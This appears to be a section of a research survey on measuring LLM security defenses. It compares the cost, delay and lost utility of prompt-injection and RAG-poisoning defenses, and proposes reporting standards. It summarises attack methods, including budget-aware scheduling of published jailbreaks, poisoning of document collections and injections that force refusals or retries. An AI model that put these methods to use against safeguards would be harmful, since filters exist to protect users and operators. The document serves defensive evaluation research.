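An attacker with a large collection of known attacks can also save money by trying them in a better order. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tested this in October 2026 with 30 published jailbreaks, 100 harmful requests and at most five attempts per request. The simplest scheduler always starts with the attacks that worked best in an earlier test. Another, Thompson sampling, updates its estimates of how well each attack works after every request and sometimes tries less proven attacks. A third also prompts GPT-4o for the attacks that suit the request.

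These are the results for GPT-5.2, alone and behind the Llama Guard filter. The last column divides the average number of tokens per request by the success rate:

| Setting and scheduler | Success within five attempts | Attack tokens | Scheduler tokens | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, fixed order | 77.0% | 3,535 | 0 | 4,600 |
| No filter, Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 2,426 | 0 | 3,100 |
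| No filter, GPT-4o with feedback | 79.8% | 2,446 | 11,885 | 18,000 |
| Llama Guard, fixed order | 19.0% | 13,321 | 0 | 70,000 |
| Llama Guard, Thompson sampling | 25.4% | 11,557 | 0 | 46,000 |
| Llama Guard, GPT-4o with feedback | 34.6% | 10,731 | 11,817 | 65,000 |

Without the filter, GPT-4o's advice saved about 1,100 attack tokens per request compared with the fixed order, but generating it used almost 12,000. About 90% of what GPT-4o read was the same each time, and providers usually charge much less for repeated text, so the advice costs less than the same number of new tokens would. With the filter, the advice nearly doubled the success rate. Thompson sampling used the fewest tokens per success with or without the filter, but an attacker who mainly wants to break as many requests as possible might still pay for the advice.

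Much of the benefit depended on the earlier test, whose attempts are not counted in the table. The test covered 50 other requests, so running every attack once on each would take 1,500 attempts. Without those results, the attacks would be tried in random order, which lowered the first-attempt success rate on GPT-5.2 from 36% to 5%. The test is further search effort, which an attacker can spread over many targets or avoid by using someone else's published results.

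### Should tests limit the attacker's computation?

Nasr and colleagues think that testers should not artificially restrict the attacker's computing power. They say they are studying whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that a defense can rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, when an attack would need more computation than current technology can supply. They say a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours falls far short of this standard.

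Ehghaghi and colleagues draw on another tradition in security, which measures a lock or a cipher by the work needed to break it. Real attackers have limited budgets and want a return on them. They therefore argue that defenders should make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, and that defenders don't need perfect robustness.

Nasr and colleagues' tests can refute a claim that a defense holds against a capable attacker. Even when they do, a cost curve can show which less determined attackers would give up. A bank and a recipe website could use the same curve and reach different decisions, because they may face attackers willing to spend different amounts.

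The main problem with Ehghaghi and colleagues' argument is that a measured cost reflects only the least expensive attack tried so far, and a better attack may cost far less. Beyer and colleagues cut the computation needed for existing attacks by up to a factor of 100. *AdversariaLLM* raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models just by correcting software errors in how the attack's text was divided into tokens. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no adaptive attacks, which would probably lower the costs they measured.

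These attacks also use very little compute by the standard Nasr and colleagues have in mind. A complete GCG run over 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single GPU, or about one to three minutes per request. An attack could use a hundred times as much compute and still be within reach of someone with a few rented machines.

No tester can run an unlimited attack. Even Nasr and colleagues capped their search at 800 queries per scenario. Every published success rate therefore depends on some limit on the attack, whether or not the paper reports it.

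A curve that runs up to a large, stated maximum can serve both purposes. Suppose the company tests two filters against an attacker who can spend up to $1,000 per scenario:

| Attacker's spending per scenario | Success against filter A | Success against filter B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 60% | 5% |
| $100 | 85% | 20% |
| $1,000 | 90% | 90% |

Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defense is secure against a well-funded attacker, and the last row shows that neither filter is. The rows above it show that filter B would stop most attackers who are unwilling to spend more than $100. That is useful against petty fraud, but a supplier hoping to divert a $20,000 payment would spend the full $1,000. If the testers had stopped at $100, they could have reported B's 20% at that price, but not how B performs against attackers who spend more.

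Each row should use whichever attack works best at that price, since an attacker would do the same. The curve also needs a date, because cheaper computing or a newly published attack can cut the cost of breaking the same filter from $1,000 to $10.

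## What a defense costs in lost tasks, delay and computation

Defending a system has a price too, and its operator and users pay it. There are three main costs:

- Lost tasks are ordinary tasks that the system completes without the defense but not with it. Most papers report only the net fall in benign utility.
- Latency overhead is the extra time the defense adds to each request.
- Added computation is the extra tokens, processor time or memory each request needs, often converted into money.

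An attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure lost tasks, delay or computation. A system that refuses every request usually has an ASR of zero, and some real defenses block almost as much. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2025) tested a tool filter, in which a model picks the tools a task needs and software blocks the rest. With o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but the agents completed only 4 of the 97 ordinary tasks (about 4%), compared with 58% and 75% without the filter. GPT-4o still completed 66% of the tasks with the same filter, so the share of tasks lost also depends on the model.

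In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues pointed out that an agent can raise its accuracy by calling a model more often. They plotted accuracy against dollar cost on a programming benchmark and found that simple strategies such as retrying matched more elaborate agents for less money. Security results need at least one more axis, because a defense can also look good if it makes the agent do less work.

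### Utility and robustness over 13 benchmarks

In *PISmith* (March 2026), Yin, Geng and colleagues compared seven defenses. They trained a language model to write injections, rewarding it when one worked, and used it to attack a small open model, Qwen3-4B. They tested the defenses on 13 benchmarks covering question answering, retrieval and long documents. The attacker wrote ten injections per case, and ASR@1 is the average success rate of a single injection. Utility is the average task score with no attack.

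| Defense | Utility | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 92% | 100% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 0.74 | 91% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.73 | 92% | 99% |
| PromptArmor | 0.74 | 92% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 0.72 | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | 0.66 | 89% | 96% |
| DataFilter | 0.63 | 49% | 71% |
| DataSentinel | 0.55 | 52% | 63% |

The three defenses that kept utility within a point of the original stopped almost no attacks. DataSentinel and DataFilter stopped the most attacks but reduced utility on ordinary tasks the most. PromptGuard had lower utility and higher attack success rates than PIGuard.

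DataSentinel's averages hide two very different situations:

| Benchmarks | Utility, without → with DataSentinel | ASR@10 with DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| 7 on question answering and retrieval | 0.97 → 0.91 | 93% |
| 6 on long documents | 0.48 → 0.13 | 28% |

On one long-document benchmark that involves finding a passage, DataSentinel reduced utility from 1.00 to 0.08, and ASR@10 was 3%. The attacks probably failed there because it blocked nearly everything, harmless or not. Where it let the model work normally, it stopped few attacks. So its 63% doesn't mean it is moderately strong everywhere.

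Yin and colleagues conclude that current defenses can't both preserve utility and withstand adaptive attacks. That conclusion fits the results for these seven defenses on this model, but the comparison doesn't include rules on tool calls, such as Progent's, which are hard to apply to question answering.

How much utility is worth giving up for a defense depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do. Suppose a filter makes the company assistant fail 5% of ordinary requests, and each failure costs $2 of staff time, an average of $0.10 per request. The filter also cuts an attack's success rate from 50% to 30%. If a successful attack would cost the company $20,000, the filter saves an average of $4,000 per attacked request and pays for itself if more than one request in 40,000 is attacked. If a successful attack would cost only $20, the threshold is one in 40. Delay and computation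 add to the filter's cost and raise these thresholds.

### One defense at several settings

Many defenses have a setting that trades utility for security, so one pair of utility and security results describes only one setting. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defense that rewrites outside text to make it less commanding, runs the agent's next step again on the rewritten text, and blocks any tool call that doesn't reappear. With GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest rewriting gave a benign utility of 76.5% and an ASR of 12.2%. The default gave a utility of 70.6% and the strongest 67.6%, both with an ASR of zero. These utility percentages are consistent with a test of 34 tasks, in which case the default completed two fewer tasks than the weakest setting and one more than the strongest.

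A paper can also measure security at one setting and utility at another. AttriGuard reports its main results at the default setting but tests adaptive attacks against the strongest one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the benign utility of 67.4% and the adaptive ASR of 6.6% therefore come from different settings. The difference in utility between them may be small, but a buyer can't assume that one setting achieves both numbers.

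### When a defense seems to improve the system

Some defenses help models complete more ordinary tasks. *AttriGuard* reports that MetaSecAlign, a Llama model trained to resist injection, completed 78% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% for the original Llama model. Llama often made small formatting mistakes in its tool calls, such as omitting a brace, and the extra training mostly fixed them. IPIGuard, which plans the order of tool calls in advance, raised Gemini's completion rate from 58% to 74%, partly because Gemini otherwise tended to stop and ask for the current time.

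An operator could get these benefits without the security part, so the fair baseline is a system with the same improvements and no defense. *EcoSafeRAG* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows this comparison for a RAG defense that splits retrieved documents into sentences, keeps the relevant ones and then looks for signs of poisoning. On HotpotQA with the Vicuna model, accuracy on clean data was 39% with plain RAG, 63% with the complete defense and 65% with only the sentence splitting and selection. The poisoning check therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

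### How to measure delay

Suppose the undefended company assistant shows the first word of its answer after 0.5 seconds and finishes after 3 seconds. The company is considering a filter that takes 20 milliseconds and a second model call that takes one second. The second model can either check the retrieved documents while the first model writes or check the finished answer before the employee sees it. If it rejects the answer, the assistant drops the suspicious document and tries once more.

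| Setup | First word | Full answer | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.50 s | 3.00 s | 1 |
| Fast filter | 0.52 s | 3.02 s | 1 |
| Filter, then a check of the documents alongside the answer | 1.02 s | 3.02 s | 2 |
| Filter, then a check of the finished answer | 4.02 s | 4.02 s | 2 |
| The same, with one retry | 8.02 s | 8.02 s | 4 |

Checks that run in sequence add up their times, but checks that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, so a check can double the number of model calls without delaying the full answer. The two ways of using the second model also differ in what they catch, because only a check of the finished answer can detect that the first model repeated the false bank details.

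Checking the finished answer adds a third to the total time but makes the first word take eight times as long to arrive, because the assistant has to hold back the whole text until the check is done. Employees who start reading immediately will notice the wait for the first word more than the increase in total time. For an agent that works unattended for several minutes, the time to the first word hardly matters.

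Testers should report the median and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of requests finish, because an average can hide occasional long waits. If the check wrongly rejects 4% of clean answers, the median and 95th percentile are both 4.02 seconds, and the average is 4.18. If it rejects 6%, the median stays the same and the average rises only to 4.26, but the 95th percentile rises to 8.02.

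The test conditions matter as well:

- Hardware can change both the times and their order.
- Batching, which processes several requests together, uses a GPU more efficiently but can make each request wait for the others. A test that sends one request at a time misses this.
- Caching saves work that the system has already done. The company could check each document once, when someone uploads it, but a check that depends on the question has to run each time.
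- The number of documents affects some checks much more than others. Reading 20 documents instead of 5 takes four times the work, while comparing every pair takes 19 times, since there are 190 pairs instead of 10.

### Delays of RAG filters

Kumar and Sahaym timed the filters from their poisoning tests on one desktop processor, an AMD Ryzen 7 5700G, without a GPU. These are average times per query:

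| Filter | Time | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| DRS | 0.4 ms | Arithmetic on the documents' vectors |
| RAGDefender | 19 ms | Clustering and word statistics |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 125 ms | Clustering and text comparison |
| RAGuard | 487 ms | A small language model scores parts of each document |
| Perplexity threshold | 503 ms | A small language model scores each document |
| Contradiction check | 7,258 ms | A model compares documents for contradictions |

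The contradiction check took about 380 times as long as RAGDefender. Slower defenses weren't reliably more secure, since the perplexity threshold missed all of PoisonedRAG's original passages for Natural Questions.

A GPU could change the order because it can do a neural network's many multiplications at the same time, but it would do little to speed up clustering a handful of passages. If a GPU made the last three filters 50 times faster and left the others unchanged, RAGuard and the perplexity threshold would each take about 10 milliseconds and be faster than RAGDefender. The contradiction check would take 145 milliseconds and still be the slowest. The factor of 50 is invented, and copying data to the GPU also takes time, so an operator would have to measure the filters' speed on its own machines.

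RAGDefender's developers, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), report in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* that it took 0.774 seconds per iteration, about 40 times the figure above. The computers differed, and the two measurements may have covered different steps. Kim and colleagues call RAGDefender 12 times faster than RobustRAG, a defense that has the language model answer from each passage separately. But RobustRAG's time includes running the model, while RAGDefender's probably doesn't include writing the answer, since it was nearly the same for all six language models (0.759 to 0.782 seconds). If writing an answer takes two seconds, a complete system with RAGDefender takes about 2.8 seconds, about 3.4 times faster than RobustRAG's average of 9.6 seconds.

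Their costs are also hard to interpret. For RobustRAG on LLaMA-7B, they list a running time of 10.8 seconds and a cost of $1.56 per iteration, counting only the GPU's electricity. A GPU drawing 300 watts for 10.8 seconds uses about a hundredth of a cent of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the $1.56 must cover something like 10,000 questions. The $59 they list for GPT-4o probably does too, which would make it less than a cent per question. The memory figures are clearer. RobustRAG needed 15 to 34 gigabytes of GPU memory to run the open models, while RAGDefender needed no GPU.

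RAGDefender also seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In slides on the work, Kim and colleagues report that accuracy drops by up to 2% when nobody attacks and that the defense keeps 97% of the passages containing the right answer. They also report inconsistent behavior when the system retrieves more than ten documents, so these figures may not apply in that case.

Yao and colleagues report EcoSafeRAG's delay as a ratio, 1.16 times that of plain RAG. Comparing this with RAGDefender's 0.774 seconds requires knowing how long the undefended system takes. The two overheads would be equal if plain RAG took 4.8 seconds per question, and RAGDefender's would be larger on a faster system. EcoSafeRAG also cut the model's input by 48% to 80% because it passes on selected sentences instead of whole documents. The delay still rose because another neural network first has to encode the sentences. An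 operator that pays per token might save money while its users wait longer.

For agents also, a defense that uses fewer tokens can take longer to run. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) introduces Tool-Guard, a defense that plans in isolation from untrusted tool descriptions. On AgentDojo, Tool-Guard used less than half as many tokens as Progent, but it took 3.7 times as long as the undefended agent, while Progent took 1.2 times as long.

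### Running the model twice

MELON, the defense that repeats each step without the user's real request, roughly doubles the number of model calls. Zhu and colleagues estimate it doubles the cost of using a commercial model. They expect little extra delay because the two runs can be done in parallel and share most of their text, which allows caching.

In *AttriGuard*'s tests under attack, MELON raised the average time from 11.5 to 16.6 seconds on Gemini and from 14.2 to 29.5 seconds on Llama 3.3 70B. The time on Llama roughly doubled, as one would expect if MELON's two runs happened one after the other. The number of input tokens rose by 84% on Llama but fell by 6% on Gemini. MELON ends the whole run when it detects an attack, which could explain the drop on Gemini.

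MELON also stops some ordinary tasks. GPT-4o's benign utility fell from 80.4% to 68.0%, a net loss of 12 of the 97 tasks. Zhu and colleagues found nine false alarms, all on tasks in which the user told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. They argue that the alarms weren't mistakes because these tasks are real security risks. Blocking them is a reasonable security policy, but evaluators still have to count them as lost tasks because the user doesn't get them done.

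### Planning before reading

CaMeL has a model turn the user's request into a program before it reads any outside text, so the program must already contain the steps for handling each tool's output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that ordinary agents can work out an output's structure by looking at it, while CaMeL needs a description in advance. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't cover output structure, so CaMeL's developers added this information for their own tests. Tests that omit it will probably understate CaMeL's usefulness.

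Other researchers have measured large losses in task completion or speed. *ActGuard* (2026) used AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo. The times and completion rates in the table come from runs under attack, except for AttriGuard's completion rates, which come from runs without an attack.

| Test | Time per task, without → with CaMeL | Tasks completed, without → with CaMeL |
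|---|---|---|
| *AttriGuard*, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5 → 165.5 s | 57.6% → 38.0% |
| *AttriGuard*, Llama 3.3 70B | 14.2 → 105.4 s | 59.8% → 37.0% |
| *ActGuard*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.5 → 212.2 s | 35.4% → 0.0% |

CaMeL's attack success rate was zero in all three tests. On AgentDyn, the agent spent three and a half minutes per task and completed none, so the zero there isn't evidence of useful protection. The AgentDojo results are more informative because CaMeL stopped every attack while the agent still completed over a third of its tasks.

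The ratio of running time with the defense to running time without it ranges from 4 to 14, partly because the undefended agents differ so much in speed. CaMeL added more seconds on AgentDyn than on AgentDojo with either model, yet AgentDyn has the smallest ratio. Testers should therefore report the added seconds as well as the ratio.

A stronger model doesn't remove the loss of utility. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that utility fell from 98.4% to 77.0% with CaMeL in a November 2026 test using GPT-5.1. All of these papers except *Can CaMeLs Talk?* present a rival defense, so their authors had little reason to tune CaMeL well.

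*ToolFence* (2026) describes a defense that reduces delay by preparing a plan of permitted tool calls. Ordinary code approves any call that matches the plan, and only the others go to a model for review. On 200 AgentDojo cases, this defense raised the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, compared with 81.7 seconds for CaMeL. The delay should grow if tasks often depart from the plan, so the result depends on how predictable AgentDojo's tasks are.

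Both *ToolFence* and *AttriGuard* count only the tokens used by the agent doing the user's task, not those used by helper models, though their reported times include the helpers. A defense that does most of its computation in a second model can therefore appear to add almost no tokens.

### Costs in normal use and under attack

Most requests to most systems are harmless, so the cost in normal use largely determines the bill. Measurements under attack answer a different question. *AgentSentry* (2026) presents a defense that reruns parts of a task to find out what caused an action, and it reports both:

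| Average per run | Normal use, without → with | Under attack, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17.1 → 38.0 s | 26.4 → 50.1 s |
| Model calls | 4.5 → 8.0 | 4.5 → 9.6 |
| Tokens | 4,654 → 11,698 | 13,797 → 27,480 |

With the defense, the agent took 2.2 times as long in normal use and 1.9 times as long under attack. The defense added more seconds under attack, but the ratio was smaller because the undefended agent was already slower in those runs. These figures don't show how much an attack itself slows the agent, since the attacked runs cover only AgentDojo's office tasks and the normal runs cover all four environments.

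An undefended agent can also waste computation on the attacker's task, so a defense appears to add less. *AttriGuard* gives this as the reason its defense doubled the agent's tokens on Llama but added only 7% to the input on Gemini, which followed the attacker's instructions more often.

Other defenses save time by leaving more tasks unfinished. PIGuard cut the average time under attack on Gemini from 11.5 to 6.7 seconds, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 33% to 11%. Cost per completed task doesn't always reveal such a loss. In *ActGuard*'s tests, an agent with a tool filter used 5% as many price-weighted tokens as the undefended agent, but completed 5.4% of tasks instead of 35.4%. Its cost per completed task was a third of the undefended agent's, perhaps because it finished only short, easy tasks.

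### Attacks that aim to stop the work

Some attackers want the system to be slow, expensive or unavailable. Two of the four types of attacker goal in *PISmith* are of this kind: making the model claim that the user's access has expired, and making it imitate a server failure. If a filter catches a document containing such an attack and ends the request, the test counts the attack as failed, but the user still gets no answer.

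The results of Zhu and colleagues for GPT-4o show how a detector can help this attacker. The last two columns average over four attacks:

| Defense | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 69.1% | 16.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 83.5% | 77.9% | 9.2% |
| A model that looks for injections | 81.4% | 20.8% | 1.3% |
| MELON | 68.0% | 58.8% | 0.2% |

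The detector had no false alarms on ordinary tasks and stopped most attacks. But it ends the run whenever it finds planted instructions, even if the agent would have ignored them. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working would reduce completed tasks by 11 percentage points without the detector and 61 points with it. MELON does better because it intervenes only when the agent is about to act on the planted text.

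Ending the run may still be right for a bank transfer. For less dangerous work, a defense can block one action and let the agent continue. AttriGuard does this by returning an empty result with a warning. On Gemini, its agent completed 52% of tasks under attack with an ASR of zero, compared with 13% of tasks and an ASR of 0.9% for PIGuard. Argus, the defense in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, cuts off a single process or network connection instead of the whole session. It lowered utility by an average of 0.7 percentage points across four models.

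Retries let an attacker increase computation and delay. Suppose the company assistant handles 1,000 requests a day, and the check of finished answers wrongly rejects 4% of them. With one retry allowed, the assistant makes about 2,080 model calls a day. If the supplier then plants a document that makes the check reject every answer to 100 of those requests, the total rises only to about 2,270. With ten retries allowed, the total would be about 4,100, and each of the 100 affected employees would wait 44 seconds for a refusal. A limit of one retry keeps the wait to 8 seconds, but the supplier can still prevent those employees from getting an answer.

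## Proposed standards for reporting security results

Cost is one of about a dozen things a reader needs to know about a security result, and many papers leave out several of them. Research groups have therefore proposed lists of what every paper should report. The fullest list for RAG is Xu and colleagues' SLOT card, a short form named after its first four fields: surface, layer, objective and target.

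### The fields of the SLOT card

The surface is the point where the attacker acts, and the layer is the point where the defense acts. Each surface has a matching layer. The last two columns count the papers in Xu and colleagues' survey by where their main attack or defense acts:

| Point | Attack surface | Defense layer | Attack papers | Defense papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval | Poisoning the collection | Checking and tracing documents | 42 | 4 |
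| During retrieval | Manipulating the query, ranking or retriever | Filtering or reweighting results | 5 | 12 |
| After retrieval | Instructions in retrieved text | Isolating passages, making answers robust | 1 | 21 |
| Private content | Extracting it | Permissions and privacy methods | 16 | 19 |

Many of the 33 defenses in the second and third rows are designed to catch poison that entered the collection earlier, so the gap between 42 and 4 doesn't mean that most poisoning attacks face no defense. But these defenses have to catch the poison every time the system retrieves it, while a check when material enters the collection needs to succeed only once.

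The objective is the security property the attacker wants to break, and it determines what the testers should measure:

- An attack on integrity makes the system give or act on content the attacker chose. Testers should report how many tasks the system still completes and how often its answers stay correct under attack.
- An attack on availability makes the system refuse or fail. Testers should report refusals, failures and the resources used.
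- An attack on confidentiality reveals protected content. Testers should report how much the attacker recovered and how many queries it took.

A defense can score perfectly on a measure that doesn't fit its objective, such as one that counts copied text when the goal is to protect the information in it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that removes text copied from protected documents. The filter reduced the copying of 20-token passages to zero, but an attacker who had three queries and could adapt each one to the previous reply still recovered 48% of the hidden facts from a system running Qwen3-8B.

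The target field records whether the attacker knows the exact questions in advance or aims at a range of future questions or at unknown records. The attacker in PoisonedRAG knows the questions, while the supplier attacking the company assistant can only guess how staff will phrase theirs. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of 64 attack papers have the broader kind of target, but only 2 of 56 defense papers and 1 of 15 evaluation papers do. Tests with known questions can make a defense look stronger than it is, because the attacker can paste the question into the poison and some filters detect little besides that.

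The other eight fields are shorter:

- *Knowledge and access* covers what the attacker knows about the system and what the attacker can read, change or query.
- The *budget* depends on the surface. For poisoning it includes the number of planted documents, and for extraction the number of queries.
- *Victim setup* identifies the system under attack, including its model, retriever and settings.
- *Assumptions* are conditions the result depends on. RobustRAG's guarantee, for example, requires the honest evidence to outweigh the malicious evidence.
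- *Adaptive status* states whether the attacker knew about the defense and tried to defeat it.
- *Utility* is how well the system does its ordinary work.
- *Latency* is the delay.
- *Uncertainty* covers confidence intervals and variation between runs.

The card's most serious omission is the judge. Two judges reached opposite verdicts on the same TrustRAG answers, and two cards could list those verdicts without showing that the judges differed. The card also has no separate field for who ran the test or for false positives, which an average utility score can hide.

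### A test harness that exists on paper

A card describes a test after the fact. Xu and colleagues also propose a harness, a common frame for running tests, so that more of the results would be comparable from the start. It divides a RAG system into six stages:

1. outside sources supply the raw content;
2. software cuts it up and indexes it;
3. the retriever finds and ranks passages;
4. software assembles the prompt;
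5. the model writes an answer;
6. the system delivers the answer and repairs any damage.

Testers would run attacks through the four surfaces and place defenses at the four layers. They would record each result by objective and target type, which gives six combinations. Developers who claim that a system is completely protected would need a control for every surface, and testers would attack each control separately, knowing everything about it except secrets such as keys.

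The harness is a specification, and Xu and colleagues say they are not supplying software. They have released only their screening records and the labels for 135 papers. Nobody has therefore shown that the interfaces fit existing defenses such as TrustRAG, which filters passages at one stage and resolves conflicts at another. Testers would also need to attack the whole system, because testing controls one at a time would miss some failures. If a filter wrongly drops two honest passages, a later step that follows the majority may choose the attacker's answer, even though each control did well when tested alone.

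### Four results on different scales

Xu and colleagues compare four well-known studies to show why a shared reporting form is needed. Two of them, PoisonedRAG and RobustRAG, appeared earlier in this report. The other two are Topic-FlipRAG, an attack that shifts the opinions in a system's answers on a topic, and BIPIA, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

| Study | Attacker | Reported result |
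|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Knows the question and plants five passages for it | 97% attack success on Natural Questions |
| Topic-FlipRAG | Knows the topic but not the exact questions | Attack success value of 0.49 with Qwen2.5 |
| RobustRAG | Knows the defense and corrupts a limited share of the evidence | Certified accuracy of 69–71% on one question set and 31–38% on another |
| BIPIA | Plants instructions in outside content | Attack success and utility for 25 models |

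The first two numbers measure an attacker's success, so lower is better for the defender, but 0.49 is a shift in stance over many questions, not the share of questions on which the attack succeeded. RobustRAG's number measures the defender's success: a certified accuracy of 70% means that, for 70% of the questions, a proof guarantees a correct answer whatever the attacker writes within the limit. RobustRAG's attack success rate isn't 30%, because the remaining questions include some the system would get wrong without an attack and some the proof can't settle. BIPIA's entry has no single headline number.

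Four completed cards would make these differences obvious. They wouldn't put the results on one scale, because someone would still have to test PoisonedRAG against RobustRAG on the same collection.

### Other proposals

The other proposals come from people who ran into particular problems, and each is strongest on its own problem.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing attack success rates define exactly what each rate measures, compare only rates that estimate comparable quantities, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack. They also ask testers to check that the test cases belong in the test. They examined ten requests about political activities from one published set of "harmful" requests and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not break it in two, and be borderline in seven. They exempt red teaming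 that only looks for examples of failure, because one real example is enough for that purpose.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues proposed a protocol for testing defenses that enforce rules outside the model. They ask evaluators to report usefulness, approval requests and the monitor's overhead as well as attack success. In their own first run, these extra measures revealed drawbacks of Progent. It cut attack success, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell from 45% to 27%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. The run used only one of the four proposed kinds of attack, and the results include no approval rate.

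*AdversariaLLM* is software, so it can record the attacker's resources automatically. It also saves every setting and the exact tokens the model received. These details matter because some models' prompt templates insert the current date, so the same test run a month later sends a different prompt. Processing prompts in batches can also change the replies. With Llama 3.1 8B, a standard implementation running in batches reproduced the single-prompt reply only 19% of the time, compared with 71% for the toolbox's own version. The toolbox includes tests of whether models refuse harmless requests, but it focuses on jailbreaks and doesn't yet directly support filters added around a model.

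Kumar and Sahaym propose two numbers for poisoned collections, containment and length overlap, which any author can calculate in minutes. Readers can use these numbers to see when a filter may have had an easy clue.

The newest proposal is a November 2026 checklist by Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*. They classify injections by nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the source is one the system trusts, whether the attack is split over several inputs, whether it waits for a condition and whether it changes the agent's memory. A defense developer should:

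- state what information about the system is needed to classify the attacks;
- state where the defense acts and which properties that could affect;
- break down the tested attacks by category and combination;
- list the categories that are out of scope;
- generate new test cases for categories that existing benchmarks neglect.

Nine benchmarks together leave 19 of the 144 category pairs untested. To test whether such gaps matter, Chang and colleagues took 40 AgentDojo office cases on which an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna never failed. They generated a variant of each in which the attack was conditional, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of an action or answer. Seven of the 40 variants succeeded with no defense. Eight succeeded against MELON, three each against a small classifier and PromptArmor, and one against CaMeL.

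With 40 cases, seven and eight are practically the same result, and some variants also changed the user's task, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the three properties. It does show that zero successes on the old cases was a poor guide to results on the new ones. It also exposes a weakness in the checklist, since a developer could tick all five items without reporting how many user tasks the agent completed under each defense. The classifier and PromptArmor both let through 7.5% of the attacks, but the agent completed 40% of the user tasks with the classifier and 90% with PromptArmor.

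The table compares what the six proposals ask for:

| Proposal | Success | Adaptivity | Attacker cost | False positives | Latency | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOT card, Xu and colleagues | Measure depends on the objective | Must be stated | Budget | Only through utility | Yes | The judge |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Exact definition, with the judge's accuracy | Part of the attack conditions | Part of the attack conditions | The judge's, not the defense's | No | Cost of the defense |
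| Narisetty and colleagues | Harmful actions | Attacker knows the rules | No | Through utility and approval requests | Monitor's overhead | Number of attempts, harm done only through text |
| *AdversariaLLM* | Choice of 13 judges | Not required | Queries, time and computation | Refusals of harmless requests | No | Defenses around the model |
| Kumar and Sahaym's two numbers | No | No | No | No | No | Everything except the planted texts |
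| Chang and colleagues' checklist | No | No | No | No | No | Everything except the attacks covered |

None of the proposals would be enough alone. The SLOT card is the best base because it covers the most, and adding the judge's accuracy, the false-positive rate and the number of attempts would fill its worst gaps. The last two rows look empty only because the columns are about results. Those two proposals describe the test material, which the other four describe only vaguely.

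Authors should also write the fields out in words, because the same code can have different meanings in different sources. In the SLOT card, "L3" is a defense that acts after retrieval and "T2" is a broad target. In Chu's survey of agent security, "L3" is the agent's memory and "T2" is an attack that lasts one session.

### What audits of published papers found

Two surveys from 2026 seem to disagree about current practice. Xu and colleagues write that few RAG defenses have faced attackers who know the defense, and name RobustRAG and RAGShield as notable exceptions. Liu and colleagues rate 51% of papers in one group as low concern on adaptive testing, meaning the raters saw no serious problem there.

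The choice of papers partly explains the difference. The 51% applies to 47 papers on poisoning, injection and tracing answers to sources, a field that adopted adaptive testing from earlier work on adversarial attacks. Of all 118 defense papers in the audit, 48 (41%) include adaptive tests. Of the 71 outside that field, which mostly concern privacy, permissions and detecting the use of a document collection, 24 do, or about a third. Xu and colleagues cover 56 defense papers, 19 of them on access control and privacy, and their search ended in April 2026, while the audit's ended in July.

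The criteria differ too. Xu and colleagues make a general observation without a count, and it is probably too harsh, since their own list includes RAGuard, whose developers designed two attacks to evade it. Liu and colleagues had pairs of trained annotators rate each paper, but a paper can be rated low concern without testing an attacker who learns from replies. Only 11 of the 118 papers allowed the attacker several queries with feedback, so at least 37 of the 48 papers with good ratings must have earned them another way, perhaps with an attack designed around the defense. A good rating also doesn't mean that the defense survived. In the group of 47, 45% of the papers report an adaptive attack as one way their defense can fail.

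Other parts of the audit are more worrying. Liu and colleagues have high concern about uncertainty for 72 of the 118 papers, because they give single estimates without intervals, repeated runs or statistical tests. They have some concern about independence for 109, because developers nearly always test their own defenses against attacks they set up themselves, and 108 papers report that the defense improved protection. Two other teams measured higher attack success rates against Progent than its developers did, which suggests that independence can matter, although the teams used different models. By contrast, no paper raised high concern about how it defined its threat model, so authors seem to describe attackers well enough but test their defenses gently.

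Attack success rate, or a similar measure of integrity, appears in 61 of the 118 papers. A low value can mean that injections rarely succeeded in one paper and that attackers rarely extracted personal data in another, so readers can't tell from the name alone what the defense protected.

*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026), a smaller review, found even less systematic testing. Of its 43 publications, 31 present attacks and 9 present defenses. Many of the proposed countermeasures come from the closing pages of attack papers, which don't evaluate them systematically. Xu and colleagues' ratio was 64 to 56, so the apparent balance between attack and defense research depends on who selects the papers.

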